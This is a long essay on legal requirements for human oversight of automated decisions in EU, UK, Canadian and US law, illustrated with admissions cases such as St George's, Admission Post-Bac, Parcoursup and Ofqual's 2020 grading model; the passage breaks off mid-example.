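The European Parliament has no position yet, and its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, described the camps in Parliament as far apart in early October. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, Parliament will probably settle its position in February 2027 and can negotiate with the Council only after that. The present Article 22 applies until Parliament and the Council agree.

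Even the Commission's version would probably change little for state schools and public universities, because it mainly loosens the exception for contracts. A private university, or a company that runs online exams for a fee, would have more to gain.

### The UK's move from prohibition to permission

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but on 5 February 2026 it replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR. An institution may now take significant decisions by software alone on most of the usual legal grounds, as long as it tells people about the decision, lets them make representations and contest the result, and provides human intervention if they ask for it. A restriction close to the old prohibition now applies only to decisions that use special category data.

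A British university could therefore let software refuse applicants even if no law specifically authorises automation. Refused applicants could still have a person look at their case, but only if they asked. This shifts the usual safeguard from human involvement in the decision to review afterwards.

Under the new law, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision", which puts into British statute a point that EU regulators make in guidelines. Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision was reached by profiling. But ministers can also make regulations, with Parliament's approval, on whether a type of involvement counts as meaningful. A government could use this power to rule out rubber-stamping, or to approve a form of review that a court would have considered inadequate.

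Police have parallel rules in sections 50A to 50D of the Data Protection Act 2018, which took full effect on the same day. These cover only decisions with an adverse legal effect or a similarly significant adverse effect. A decision that uses sensitive data, including biometric data that identify a person, may not be solely automated unless the person has explicitly consented or a law requires or authorises it. Section 50B doesn't specify how precise that law must be, so it is arguable whether a power that existed long before face recognition is enough.

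Police can also withhold the four safeguards when necessary for certain reasons, such as protecting an investigation or public security. If they do, they must reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. This helps people who don't know about the decision, because someone must review it even if they never ask, but the reviewer hears only the police's side.

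### What makes involvement meaningful

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published draft guidance on the new rules on 31 March 2026. Its *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) covers the UK GDPR and refers police to separate guidance. The consultation closed on 29 May, according to Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making ICO consults on new guidance following DUAA reforms*. No final version had appeared by August, when the law firm Edwin Coe wrote in *AI and recruitment the ICO is watching* that it expected one later in the year. A statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions is to follow.

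Wiggin's *Automated decision making ICO consults on guidance* explains that the ICO would define "decision" broadly to cover a conclusion or outcome about a person. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* reports that the ICO also wants human involvement to be active and not tokenistic. According to the law firm Stevens & Bolton, the main conditions are that the reviewer has real authority, understands the basis of the output, and can challenge or override it.

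These conditions describe what the reviewer can do, which an institution can largely establish from job descriptions and training records. The reviewer may still not do it. For example, an official with full authority to reject a score may have a queue so long that rejecting one and writing down why would mean working late.

Institutions often misjudge whether their decisions count as solely automated. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean* reports that the ICO spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and found that many were probably making solely automated recruitment decisions without realising it or knowing that safeguards applied. The sample is small and covers hiring rather than admissions, but both involve narrowing a large number of applicants to a short list. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also mentions evidence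 that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

### Four hard cases

Suppose a university's software refuses everyone who scores below 60 out of 100, and staff read the remaining files. The refusal of an applicant who scored 58 is solely automated, because nobody considers her case. Choosing the cut-off in advance is a kind of oversight, but it isn't involvement in the decision about her. Edwin Coe calls candidate-ranking tools a textbook example of automated decision-making. The university would need one of the three exceptions in the EU, but only the safeguards in the UK unless it used special category data.

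The answer is less clear if human examiners awarded the 58 marks and the computer only compared the total with the cut-off. The mark and the refusal are probably still separate decisions, and only the mark involved a person. An examiner who marks a paper may not know where the cut-off will fall, and has no say over who gets a place. The opposing argument is that the examiners made the judgement that mattered. Ofqual defended its 2020 grades in a similar way, by pointing to the part that teachers and exam board staff had played. If the cut-off leaves no discretion, a reviewer of the refusal could do little except check the mark and the arithmetic.

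A triage tool that selects people for a closer look can also decide what happens to everyone else, even if its operators assume that it decides nothing. GRADE sent borderline applicants to a full review and the apparently hopeless ones to a quick check. If the department had dropped the quick check, the program would have been refusing people by itself. In security, the burden falls on the people the tool selects. A three-minute bag search is probably not a significant effect, but the same flag could lead to hours of questioning and a missed flight. In its draft, the ICO recognises that the effect of a decision can depend on the person's circumstances. It encourages organisations to apply the safeguards to everyone unless they can reliably separate those who will suffer a significant effect from those who won't, according to Inside Privacy.

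Under SCHUFA, a court may treat a triage flag as the decision itself if the official who takes a closer look at the case nearly always follows the flag. UK courts don't have to follow SCHUFA, because it came after Brexit, but they may take it into account.

An official who approves 300 results an hour has 12 seconds for each, while the shortest typical full review at Texas takes 50 times as long. Neither EU nor UK law sets a minimum time. Twelve seconds may be enough to compare two clear photographs or notice that a form has no date of birth, but nobody can read an application essay that fast. If the results are essay scores, the review is nominal and the decisions remain solely automated, whatever formal powers the official has. If they are photo matches, more depends on how the official handles doubtful pairs. A reviewer may be doing the job properly at 300 an hour if they can set those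 pairs aside for a ten-minute check, but probably isn't if they must clear the queue by noon.

The GDPR requires the institution to be able to show that it complies. A log of approvals isn't enough to show this, but the institution could mix known errors into the queue and count how many the official catches.

The last case is a university that makes offers automatically but has a person review every refusal. If the review is real, the refusals are not solely automated, but the offers still are. Article 22 does not say that a legal effect must be unfavourable, so a strict reader would apply it to the offers too. The police rules in both the EU and the UK avoid this result by requiring an adverse effect. However, few applicants will complain about an offer, and regulators have more urgent cases.

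If software has already offered all 200 places on a course by the time a reviewer opens the refused files, the reviewer lacks the authority to change the result, even after concluding that an applicant was better than half of those who got in. The refusals are then solely automated in substance, because the automatic offers have settled them. The university could avoid this by holding back some places or by sending no offers until the review is over.

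### When software advises and a person signs

Meaningful human involvement takes a decision out of Article 22, and in the UK it also removes the four safeguards. An applicant refused by a program can demand that a person review the decision, but these rules give no such right to someone refused by an official who thought carefully but relied on a misleading score.

Samiul Huq, not the Huq who opposes a general right to a human decision, thinks public law can fill this gap. *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) relies on a duty that the House of Lords set out in *Tameside* (1976), a case that concerned school admissions. Tameside's council had agreed to replace its selective grammar schools with comprehensives. After a local election, a new council decided to keep the grammar schools, so it had to select pupils before the school year began. The education secretary doubted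 that it could do so in time, partly because teachers were threatening not to cooperate, and directed it to carry out the old plan.

Lord Diplock considered whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. The right question was whether the council was being unreasonable, not whether its selection procedure was good. The minister knew about the teachers' threat but had not found out whether the council could run a reasonably satisfactory selection without them.

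Samiul Huq argues that an official who relies on software has a similar duty to find out whether it is fit for the task. Checking the facts of the individual case is not enough if the score is unreliable. How far the official must inquire depends on the statute and on how heavily the decision relies on the system. In *AI in local decision making old duties new risks*, the law firm Browne Jacobson likewise warns that a local council may struggle to defend a decision if it cannot explain where the key data came from or how good they were.

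The standard that courts apply weakens the argument. In a later case, *Plantagenet Alliance*, the court held that it is mainly for the public body to decide what to investigate. A court will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with the inquiries made, even if further inquiries would have been sensible. Paul Craig, who wrote a leading textbook on administrative law, doubts that this is strict enough when AI contributes significantly to a decision. He suggests more searching review where fundamental rights or other important interests are at risk.

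Samiul Huq replies that the existing test already adapts. The more an authority relies on a recommendation, the more a rational decision depends on the system's reliability. The Court of Appeal has also held that wider discretion makes it more important to have the relevant information, which would apply to a university choosing among good candidates. Huq's argument is plausible for an authority that asked nothing about its software. It is less reassuring where the authority read the supplier's brochure and a short test report, because a judge could find that inadequate but not irrational. Craig's approach would give the applicant a better chance in that case, but it would draw judges into technical disputes about how much testing is enough.

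The duty would require an institution to learn about a scoring tool before using its scores. A public university that bought such a tool would need to know, for example, whether anyone had tested it on applicants with foreign qualifications. If the university had not asked, a refusal that relied heavily on the score could be open to challenge even if an admissions officer had spent 20 minutes on the file.

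## What the law demands of the system and its overseers

The rules on solely automated decisions stop applying once an official gives a case a real review. Other rules apply regardless of the official's involvement, because they govern how the system is designed and who is chosen to oversee it. The main example is the EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation that places its heaviest requirements on "high-risk" systems. It divides the duties between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. For an admissions score, the provider would usually be a software company and the deployer a university.

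The AI Act and Article 22 of the GDPR overlap only partly. A spreadsheet that refuses everyone who scores below 60 makes solely automated decisions, but it probably isn't AI under the Act, because people wrote its entire rule. GRADE, which learned its weights from a committee's past decisions, would be high-risk in the EU even if a professor read every file in full. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), human involvement "has no effect on the classification". A provider can't avoid the Act just by telling its customers to have a person review the system's decisions.

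### Designing a system that people can oversee

Article 14 of the Act covers human oversight in five paragraphs. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text as of July 2026. Paragraph 1 requires providers to design high-risk systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. A screen that showed an admissions officer a score but didn't let them open the application would presumably fail this requirement.

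Under paragraph 2, oversight must aim to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, whether they arise from intended use or foreseeable misuse. If a busy office is likely to treat an advisory score as the decision, the provider should plan for that.

Paragraph 3 requires oversight to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build measures into the product, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, essay-scoring software could hide its score until the human reader has entered one, and its instructions could limit how many essays a reader scores per day.

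Paragraph 4 lists what the system must enable its overseers to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. They must be able to understand its capacities and limits well enough to notice when something is going wrong. For face recognition, that would include knowing how the false alert rate changes with the threshold and the length of the watchlist. They must also be able to interpret the output correctly. For example, a similarity score of 0.64 is easy to misread as a 64% chance that two photographs show the same person.

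Under Article 14, overseers must be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. This is probably the weakest requirement, because people can know about a bias and still have it. A provider might try to meet it with a warning on the login page. Hiding the score until the reader has judged the essay would do more to reduce the bias, but the article doesn't require any particular method.

Finally, overseers must be able to decide not to use the system, to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to halt it in a safe state. At an automated border gate, a safe state might mean sending travellers to a staffed desk. In admissions, the power to reverse a result matters more than the power to halt the system, because the software may have scored every file before anyone notices a fault.

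Overseers must be able to do all these things. Apart from a special rule for face recognition in paragraph 5, Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve each result, so an arrangement with a human on the loop can comply. A product may also comply even if its reviewer could override any score but never does. Whether the review is nominal then depends on the deployer.

### The people a deployer must assign

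The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". These requirements nearly match the conditions for meaningful human involvement, but they don't mention time. "Support" could reasonably include time, and an institution that gives a trained official 300 files an hour would struggle to argue that it had provided enough. But Article 26 also preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources, which an understaffed university would probably cite in its defence.

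Deployers must follow the provider's instructions for use, so the university would have to obey a limit on essays per reader if the provider included one. The provider has a commercial reason to leave it out, since a product that needs fewer readers is easier to sell.

Article 26 also requires deployers to monitor the system as a whole. If a deployer has reason to think that normal use presents a risk of the kind the Act defines, it must suspend use and tell the provider and the authorities. A deployer that controls the input data must ensure that they are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must also keep the system's logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Six months is short for admissions, because an applicant refused in March who complains in October may find that the university has deleted the record. The university would then have to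 explain why six months suited a yearly admissions cycle.

A public authority may not use a high-risk system that is missing from the EU's database. Deployers must also tell people when a high-risk system listed in the Act makes or helps make decisions about them, though police follow separate rules on this. This duty to inform partly fills a gap in Article 22, because an applicant refused by an official who relied on a misleading score would at least know the score existed and could ask about it.

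### Admissions, exams, faces and borders

Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses. In education, these are deciding on admission or assigning people to institutions, evaluating learning outcomes, assessing what level of education someone should receive, and monitoring students for prohibited behaviour during tests. The biometric uses include remote biometric identification, which recognises people without their active involvement by comparing their biometric data with a database. In migration and border control, the list covers lie detectors, risk assessments of travellers, help with examining asylum, visa and residence applications, and detecting or identifying people, except by checking travel documents.

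The Commission's draft guidelines, published in May 2026, explain the limits of these categories. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the guidelines are not binding, because only the EU Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation, but national authorities are expected to follow them.

In schools, whether software is high-risk depends largely on whether its results count towards a grade. Software that proposes exam marks is high-risk. A tutoring program that only gives students feedback is not, but it becomes high-risk if the teacher uses its reports to set final grades. A tool that places new students in beginner or advanced classes is high-risk even if it only makes recommendations to teachers. The exam monitoring category covers only supervised tests, so it excludes plagiarism checks on homework.

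The draft also leaves out software that watches corridors and canteens for bullying, unless it identifies people remotely. Weapon detection is not biometric identification either, because it recognises objects, and the draft treats the detection of suspicious objects at stations and airports the same way. On this reading, a camera that raised a gun alert in a school corridor would not be high-risk under the education or biometrics headings, so Article 14 would not apply on those grounds. This is surprising, because a false gun alert could put a student in more danger than a wrong mark could.

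Face recognition counts as remote identification when people are identified without their active involvement. A passport gate that compares a traveller's face with the photograph in the passport only verifies identity, so it doesn't count. It would count if it also searched a criminal database. Cameras in the ceiling of a metro station count even if signs announce them, because passengers do nothing to take part.

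The draft gives a harder example, in which a public authority checks everyone entering a fenced-off city square against a terrorism watchlist. Visitors see notices beforehand and must stand in a marked zone facing the scanner. The Commission regards this as active involvement, so it does not classify the system as remote. Visitors know about the scan and can turn back, but their knowledge doesn't make it more accurate, and a false match could have the same consequences for them as for a passer-by.

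### What escapes as preparatory work

A system used for a purpose in Annex III can be exempt from the high-risk rules if it does not materially influence the decision. Article 6(3) allows this for systems that perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of a completed human activity, detect departures from earlier patterns of decisions, or prepare for an assessment. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, meaning that it uses personal data to evaluate things such as their abilities, reliability or behaviour.

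Preparatory tasks include indexing, searching and translating application documents, and extracting grades from a transcript into a table. They come before the assessment and involve no judgement about the applicant. Software may also sort applications by the course applied for, or return a form that is missing a page. It may not label a document "less useful" or give an applicant a score, because this influences the person who reads the file next. If a provider divides a scoring system into parts that look harmless separately but together influence the decision, the draft treats them as one system.

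Some simple tools are high-risk because they profile people. The draft's example is software that assigns children to schools by home address, siblings and available places. Such a tool can leave less room for judgement than essay scoring does, and a parent could check most of its results with a map. It still counts as profiling under the draft, so the exemption does not apply.

Scoring someone's essay is probably profiling, so Virginia Tech's essay model would not qualify for the exemption if the university were in the EU. The model also seems to do more than improve or check finished work, even though the university uses it only to confirm a human reader's score. The draft says that a tool for detecting unusual decisions must not infer criteria from past decisions and propose a new assessment based on them. A model trained on past essays seems to do this when it produces its own score,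 and a large enough gap between the two scores brings in another reader.

One of the European Commission's examples is hard to reconcile with these limits. During an online exam, a human invigilator suspects a student of cheating and uses an AI system to confirm or reject the suspicion. The system analyses the student's keystrokes and mouse movements and reports that they are consistent with cheating. The draft guidelines exempt the system on the ground that it improves a completed human activity. But a suspicion is hardly a completed assessment, and analysing a student's behaviour for signs of cheating looks like profiling under the draft's definition. The invigilator who requested the report may also be especially inclined to believe it. The final guidelines ought to drop this example or explain it.

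Providers decide for themselves whether they qualify for an exemption, but they must document the assessment and register the system. Authorities can reclassify the system and penalise a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules. A university that buys an exempt product may never have seen the provider's reasoning, though the draft encourages buyers to check the database.

### Two people for each match

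Article 14(5) bars deployers of remote biometric identification systems from acting on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This is the only paragraph of Article 14 that requires a human in the loop.

The value of a second reviewer depends largely on whether the two people judge "separately". Suppose a reviewer wrongly confirms a false match with probability f and wrongly rejects a true match with probability r. If two reviewers judge independently and both must confirm, false matches get through with probability f² and true matches are lost with probability 1 − (1 − r)². With f at 30% and r at 10%, the share of false matches that get through falls to 9%, but the share of true matches lost rises to 19%. If the second reviewer sees the first one's answer and goes along with four in five of the mistaken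 confirmations, 24% of false matches still get through, only slightly fewer than the 30% with one reviewer.

The two-person requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. The exception depends on legislation, so a police force can't waive the requirement on its own. In a country that used the exception fully, a stadium owner would still have to follow the rule, but the police outside the stadium would not. The practical argument for an exception is that a patrol may have only one officer free to look at a match before the person has walked away. The objection is that police and border officials can detain people, so their mistakes are among the most serious.

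Police must meet further conditions when they search recorded footage, even if a country waives the rule. Article 26 forbids them to take any decision with an adverse legal effect based solely on the system's output, so at least one person has to consider other evidence, such as whether the suspect was in another town at the time. A targeted search for a suspect or convicted offender also needs authorisation from a court, or from an administrative authority whose decision is binding and subject to judicial review. Police must request it beforehand or within 48 hours. An initial search to identify a suspect, based on verifiable facts linked to the offence, needs no authorisation.

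### December 2027, and what binds before then

None of these high-risk requirements applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed those for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. Lawmakers separated this amendment from the GDPR proposals in the same package, and it came into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

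The amendment's stated reasons are late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. A provider that follows an official harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the legal requirements that standard covers. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published one standard, on quality management. Until a standard covers oversight, a company designing a review screen has only the general wording of Article 14 to follow.

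If a system is already on the market or in use before December 2027, the high-risk rules apply only once its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they have not changed. A public university that buys a scoring tool in 2027 could therefore use it for almost three admissions cycles before the Act requires trained overseers. A private university might never have to comply if the tool's design does not change significantly.

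Some parts of the Act already apply. According to the European Commission's *AI Act*, the law has prohibited emotion recognition in education and real-time remote biometric identification by police in public places since February 2025. Schools may still use emotion recognition for medical or safety reasons, and police may still use live identification to find missing people and victims of certain crimes, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to locate suspects in listed serious offences.

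Providers and deployers must also take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI. The 2026 amendment softened this duty, which had previously required them to ensure a sufficient level of understanding. Until December 2027, data protection law still has the strongest rules on human review for most admissions tools.

### Canada's impact levels and the US memorandum

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the federal Treasury Board issued in 2019 and has since revised, bases its requirements on the consequences of a decision. It covers systems that federal departments use to make administrative decisions or help officials make them. Before using such a system, the department fills in a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which places the system at one of four levels. These range from level I, for effects that are slight, brief and reversible, to level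 IV, for effects that are very serious and irreversible. Software may decide without direct human involvement at levels I and II, but a person must make the final decision at levels III and IV. At every level, people must have a way to challenge a decision.

The Canadian rule is clearer than Article 14 about when a person has to decide, and it saves staff time for serious cases. It is weakest at the boundary between levels II and III, where a few optimistic answers about how easily someone could reverse a refusal may determine whether a human decides. The department answers the questionnaire itself, but the directive requires it to publish the results, which gives outsiders some chance to object.

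The US Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21 to federal agencies in April 2025. It defines AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them, train the people who operate them, and provide suitable human oversight and a route to human review or appeal. They had a year to comply, and must stop using any system that doesn't meet the requirements. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing, for example if meeting it would unacceptably impede critical operations.

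M-25-21 requires human oversight of high-impact systems, as the AI Act does, but leaves agencies to decide what oversight is suitable. Unlike Canada's rules, it doesn't reserve the final decision for a person at a fixed impact level. An agency could also describe a score as one factor among many rather than "a principal basis" for a decision, the same difficulty courts face with scores under Article 22.

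### One admissions tool and one camera system

Suppose a company sells a public university in France a tool that scores applicants and recommends whom to admit. The tool would be high-risk under Annex III of the EU AI Act. Once the rules for high-risk systems apply, the company would have to make the tool's limits clear and its scores easy to disregard. The university would have to assign trained staff with the authority to oversee the tool and tell applicants about it. The AI Act would not require anyone to read every file, although Article 22 of the GDPR might.

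The Canadian directive and the American memorandum bind only federal bodies, so most universities in the two countries, including the University of Toronto and Virginia Tech, would have no duties under them. The Royal Military College of Canada is part of the Department of National Defence, so the directive would probably cover its use of the tool. Software could refuse an applicant if the department placed the tool at level II, but only a person could do so at level III. The US Military Academy at West Point would probably have to treat the score as high-impact if it were a principal basis for admission. The academy would then have to test the tool, train its users and, where appropriate, offer rejected applicants a human review.

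The Act lets police in an EU city use live cameras to compare passers-by in a public street with a watchlist, but only for narrow purposes. From December 2027, two people would have to verify each match unless the law waived this rule. A stadium owner using ceiling cameras would also need two people, provided data protection law allowed the cameras at all. If the owner put the camera at the turnstile and made each fan face it, the draft guidelines would not treat the system as remote, so the two-person rule would not apply.

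Canada's directive would apply to a border officer's decision to admit a traveller if the officer used a match in making it, but probably not to a brief stop, which is hardly an administrative decision. The directive does not cover Toronto's city police. In the US, a federal agency using the cameras at an airport would have to follow the memorandum if a match were a principal basis for detaining someone, but a city police department using identical cameras on the street outside would not.

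Metropolitan Police officers in London work under UK data protection law and national police guidance. None of the three sets of rules covers them, so neither the AI Act's two-person rule nor its ban on live identification applies.

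## Admissions decisions with and without a human reviewer

Institutions were automating admissions decisions decades before Annex III of the AI Act listed admissions as a high-risk use. A London medical school and the French education ministry both let software reject applicants whose cases nobody had assessed. England's 2020 school exam grades are harder to classify, because teachers judged every student and a statistical model then lowered about two grades in five. At some American universities, staff make the decision, but a score influences what they read. An extra reviewer would have helped in some of these cases, but in others the software had copied the reviewers' own mistakes.

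### St George's Hospital Medical School

In the 1980s St George's, a medical school in London, had about 12 applicants for each of its 150 places. It interviewed roughly a quarter of the applicants and made offers to about 70% of those. Most rejections therefore came at the first stage, when staff used the application forms to choose whom to interview.

Geoffrey Franglen, a member of staff, wrote a program to do this first reading. According to the British Medical Journal's editorial *A Blot on the Profession* (1988), the school hoped the program would save work and remove inconsistencies between screeners. Franglen analysed how the screeners chose, then adjusted the program until, by 1979, its results had a 90 to 95% correlation with the selection panel's gradings. By 1982 the computer was doing all the initial selection.

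The national application form did not ask about race, so the school inferred it from each applicant's surname and place of birth. The program then reduced the chances of women and of people from ethnic minorities, whatever their academic record. In *A racist episode*, Collier (2020) describes discovering this in November 1986, when he was teaching at the school. He saw an administrator, William Evans, entering applications and asked him to change one applicant to a white man. The program gave a score of 19. When Evans changed the same applicant to a non-white woman, the score rose to 37. Low scores were better, so the school would have interviewed the man and rejected the woman. Franglen joined them during the conversation and told Collier that it "used to be worse".

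Collier and a colleague, Aggrey Burke, reported the school to the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that then enforced Britain's race relations law. In findings published in February 1988, the commission found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination and estimated that as many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or race. If those 60 had done as well at interview as everyone else, about 40 would have received offers each year. A minister told Parliament that the school accepted the findings and had changed its procedures, according to Hansard's *St. George's Medical School* (1988). By the time the editorial appeared, the school had offered places to three people it had previously rejected.

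Nobody at St George's checked the refusals one by one, but several people had a chance to question the program. Collier writes that a senior committee reviewed it before the school formally adopted it and saw nothing wrong. Evans raised concerns in 1984, and his manager told him to keep them confidential. Collier had noticed a handwritten number on the forms of the applicants he interviewed and had written to the dean four times to ask how the school selected students. The dean told him that Collier would not understand the program and that everything was under close review. Interviewers saw the score only for applicants who had passed the first stage, so they could not have noticed who had been rejected.

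Having someone review each refusal would probably not have helped much if the school had chosen the reviewer from the old panel. The program agreed with the panel's gradings because Franglen had built it to do so, and *A Blot on the Profession* points out that it reflected a bias that was already there. St George's is therefore mainly a case of a program copying human bias. The lack of review mattered too, but an effective reviewer would have had to be someone who didn't share the panel's assumptions.

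Supervision of the whole system might have worked better, but to detect discrimination, the school would have needed to know how many people from ethnic minorities had applied. The makeup of the student body was misleading on its own, because about 12% of students at St George's had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School, which made St George's look fairer. The commission therefore recommended that the national form ask about racial origin. It also said that all staff who use a selection program are responsible for finding out what it contains, which resembles the duty of inquiry that Samiul Huq draws from *Tameside*.

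Automation did make the discrimination easier to prove. Collier and Burke had already published an article accusing several other London medical schools of racist and sexist selection. Nobody at those schools could have relied on a human screener to give an honest comparison by judging the same form twice under different names. At St George's, Collier could make that comparison in a few minutes at Evans's keyboard.

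### Admission Post-Bac and its lottery

In France, a ministerial order of 2011 set up Admission Post-Bac, the national website through which school leavers applied for higher education. Each applicant could list up to 24 choices. Only selective courses could rank their applicants by grades, CV or interview results. If too many people applied to a non-selective course, an algorithm ranked them by three criteria from the education code rather than by copying a committee. The criteria were the school district applicants lived in, how high they had placed the course on their list, and their family situation.

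When applicants tied on all three criteria, the algorithm gave each a random number. If 150 people tied for the last 100 places, each had a two-in-three chance of a place, whatever their grades. A second algorithm then sent out offers in three rounds. Nearly 170 courses used the lottery, according to a parliamentary question published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament.

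After a complaint in November 2016, inspectors from the CNIL, France's data protection authority, visited the institute in Toulouse that ran the site. The CNIL's *Décision n° MED-2017-053 du 30 août 2017* (2017) found that universities had no control over the final ranking for their non-selective courses. A student refused by the algorithm had no other way onto the course. The ministry was therefore using software alone to make decisions with legal effects, in breach of the 1978 French law from which Article 22 of the GDPR descends.

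No one reconsidered refusals afterwards either. When students contested one, the ministry replied that the course had more applicants than places and that it had applied the legal criteria. The ministry did not mention an algorithm. The CNIL gave it three months to stop making these decisions by software alone, and told it to have a person intervene who could consider what applicants said.

This is the clearest case of absent review in admissions. A human reviewer may not have improved the placements, because no one can judge whether a student deserves a random number. None of the four legal breaches the CNIL found concerned the accuracy of the rankings. Students had no one who could correct a wrong address or consider circumstances outside the three criteria, but they needed such a person only when something had gone wrong. Reviewing decisions afterward would have met most of that need,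 provided it happened while a place could still be found.

### Parcoursup and the universities' own algorithms

A law of March 2018 replaced Admission Post-Bac with a new platform, Parcoursup, and ended the lottery. When a non-selective course has too many applicants, the head of the university now decides whom to admit based on how well applicants' plans and skills fit the course. A committee for each course examines the applications and makes proposals to the head. According to an amendment published by the Assemblée nationale, the government told parliament that, after the CNIL's decision, it had designed the law to require human intervention.

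The admissions committees still have to rank many applications, and they may use their own algorithms to do this. Parliament's law committee feared that these local algorithms would make decisions without human involvement. The government replied that this fear was not based on expert knowledge of how the admissions committees deliberate.

The dispute reached the Constitutional Council because a students' union objected to the secrecy of these algorithms. French law normally requires public bodies to disclose the rules of any algorithm they use in decisions about individuals, but the 2018 law exempted the committees. In the Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2020-834 QPC du 3 avril 2020* (2020), the judges accepted the exemption, reasoning that it protected the independence of the committees' deliberations. One of their reasons was that Parcoursup is not fully automated. Committees do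 not have to use an algorithm, and those that use one may not base a decision on it alone. The committee, and then the head of the university, must assess the merits of each application.

The judges also added the condition that each institution must publish the criteria it used, and state how far it used algorithms, once the admissions round is over. Refused applicants could already ask for the criteria and the educational reasons for their refusal, but nobody else could.

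The decision establishes what the committees must do, but not whether they do it. Suppose a committee ranks 3,000 applications by a weighted average of school grades and discusses only the 200 files nearest the cut-off. It has assessed the merits of those 200, but its review of the applicants far below them is nominal. If its report says only that it used an algorithm "to assist" its work, outsiders will not know this. The law committee's fear was therefore reasonable, and the government could not answer it just by citing the wording of the law. Evidence about how many files committees moved up or down from the algorithm's ranking would have been a better answer.

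Parcoursup also replaced one kind of fairness with another. The old criteria were the same everywhere and ignored ability, while the new ones depend on the course and the committee that sets them. An applicant cannot learn exactly how a committee will weigh her grades until after it has rejected her, although the government called the reform a major advance in transparency.

### How Ofqual calculated England's 2020 grades

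England cancelled its summer exams in March 2020 because of the pandemic. Students still needed grades in their A levels, the exams usually taken at 18, because most university offers depend on them. Ofqual asked teachers to supply the grade each student would most likely have achieved in each subject and to rank the students from strongest to weakest.

Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) explains why Ofqual did not simply award the teachers' grades. Those grades would have raised the share of A*s, the top grade, from 7.7% in 2019 to 13.9%, and the share of grades at B or above from 51.1% to 65%. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed had predicted how their students would do on a good day. Some schools were also more generous than others, which would have been unfair to students at the stricter ones. Ofqual trusted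 teachers' rankings of their students more, because research suggests that people compare students more accurately than they predict grades.

For most classes the model kept the teachers' ranking and discarded their grades. It began with the grades that the school's earlier students had achieved in the subject. It raised or lowered these results if the current students had done better or worse than the earlier ones in their exams at 16. It then handed out the resulting grades in the order of the teachers' ranking. For each grade, the formula was

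P = (1 − r)c + r(c + q − p) = c + r(q − p).

P is the predicted percentage of this year's class at a given grade or higher, and c is the percentage of the school's students who reached it in earlier years, usually the previous three. Ofqual also used national patterns to predict A-level results from students' exams at 16. This prediction is p for the school's earlier students and q for the current class, so q − p measures how much stronger the current class looks. The variable r is the proportion of students whose earlier results Ofqual could trace, using the lower figure of the two groups. If r is zero, the class gets the same distribution of grades as the earlier students.

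In Ofqual's example, a school has 35 students in a subject, and 42.7% of its students in earlier years got a B or higher. The value of r is 0.89, q is 43.7% and p is 38.3%. This gives 42.7 + 0.89 × (43.7 − 38.3), or about 47.5%, so the top 17 students receive at least a B. The calculation does not use the teachers' grades.

### One small class

Past results are a poor guide to a small class, so Ofqual gave teachers' grades some weight there. It measured size by combining the number of students this year with the total from the earlier years:

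n = 1 / (0.5/current students + 0.5/past students).

If n was below 5, the teachers' grades stood. If n was above 15, the teachers' grades had no influence. For n from 5 to 15, they received a weight of (15 − n)/10, and the model's prediction received the remaining weight.

In an invented example, a class has eight students, and its school had 24 students in the subject over the previous three years. Then n is 12, and the teachers' grades get a weight of 0.3. Ofqual can trace the earlier results of six of the eight students and all 24 past students, so r is 0.75. The current class looks slightly stronger than past classes, with q − p at 4 points for an A, 8 for a B and 4 for a C. The teachers have proposed three As, three Bs and two Cs.

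| Grade or higher | Past students (c) | Model's prediction (P) | Teachers' grades | Weighted result | Students, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12.5% | 15.5% | 37.5% | 22.1% | 2 |
| B | 37.5% | 43.5% | 75% | 53.0% | 4 |
| C | 75% | 78% | 100% | 84.6% | 7 |
| D | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 8 |

The class therefore receives two As, two Bs, three Cs and a D. Four of the eight students get a grade below their teachers' estimate. The teachers estimated a C for the student in eighth place, but she gets a D because a quarter of the school's earlier students got Ds. If the model had not used the teachers' grades at all, it would have lowered seven of the eight students' grades.

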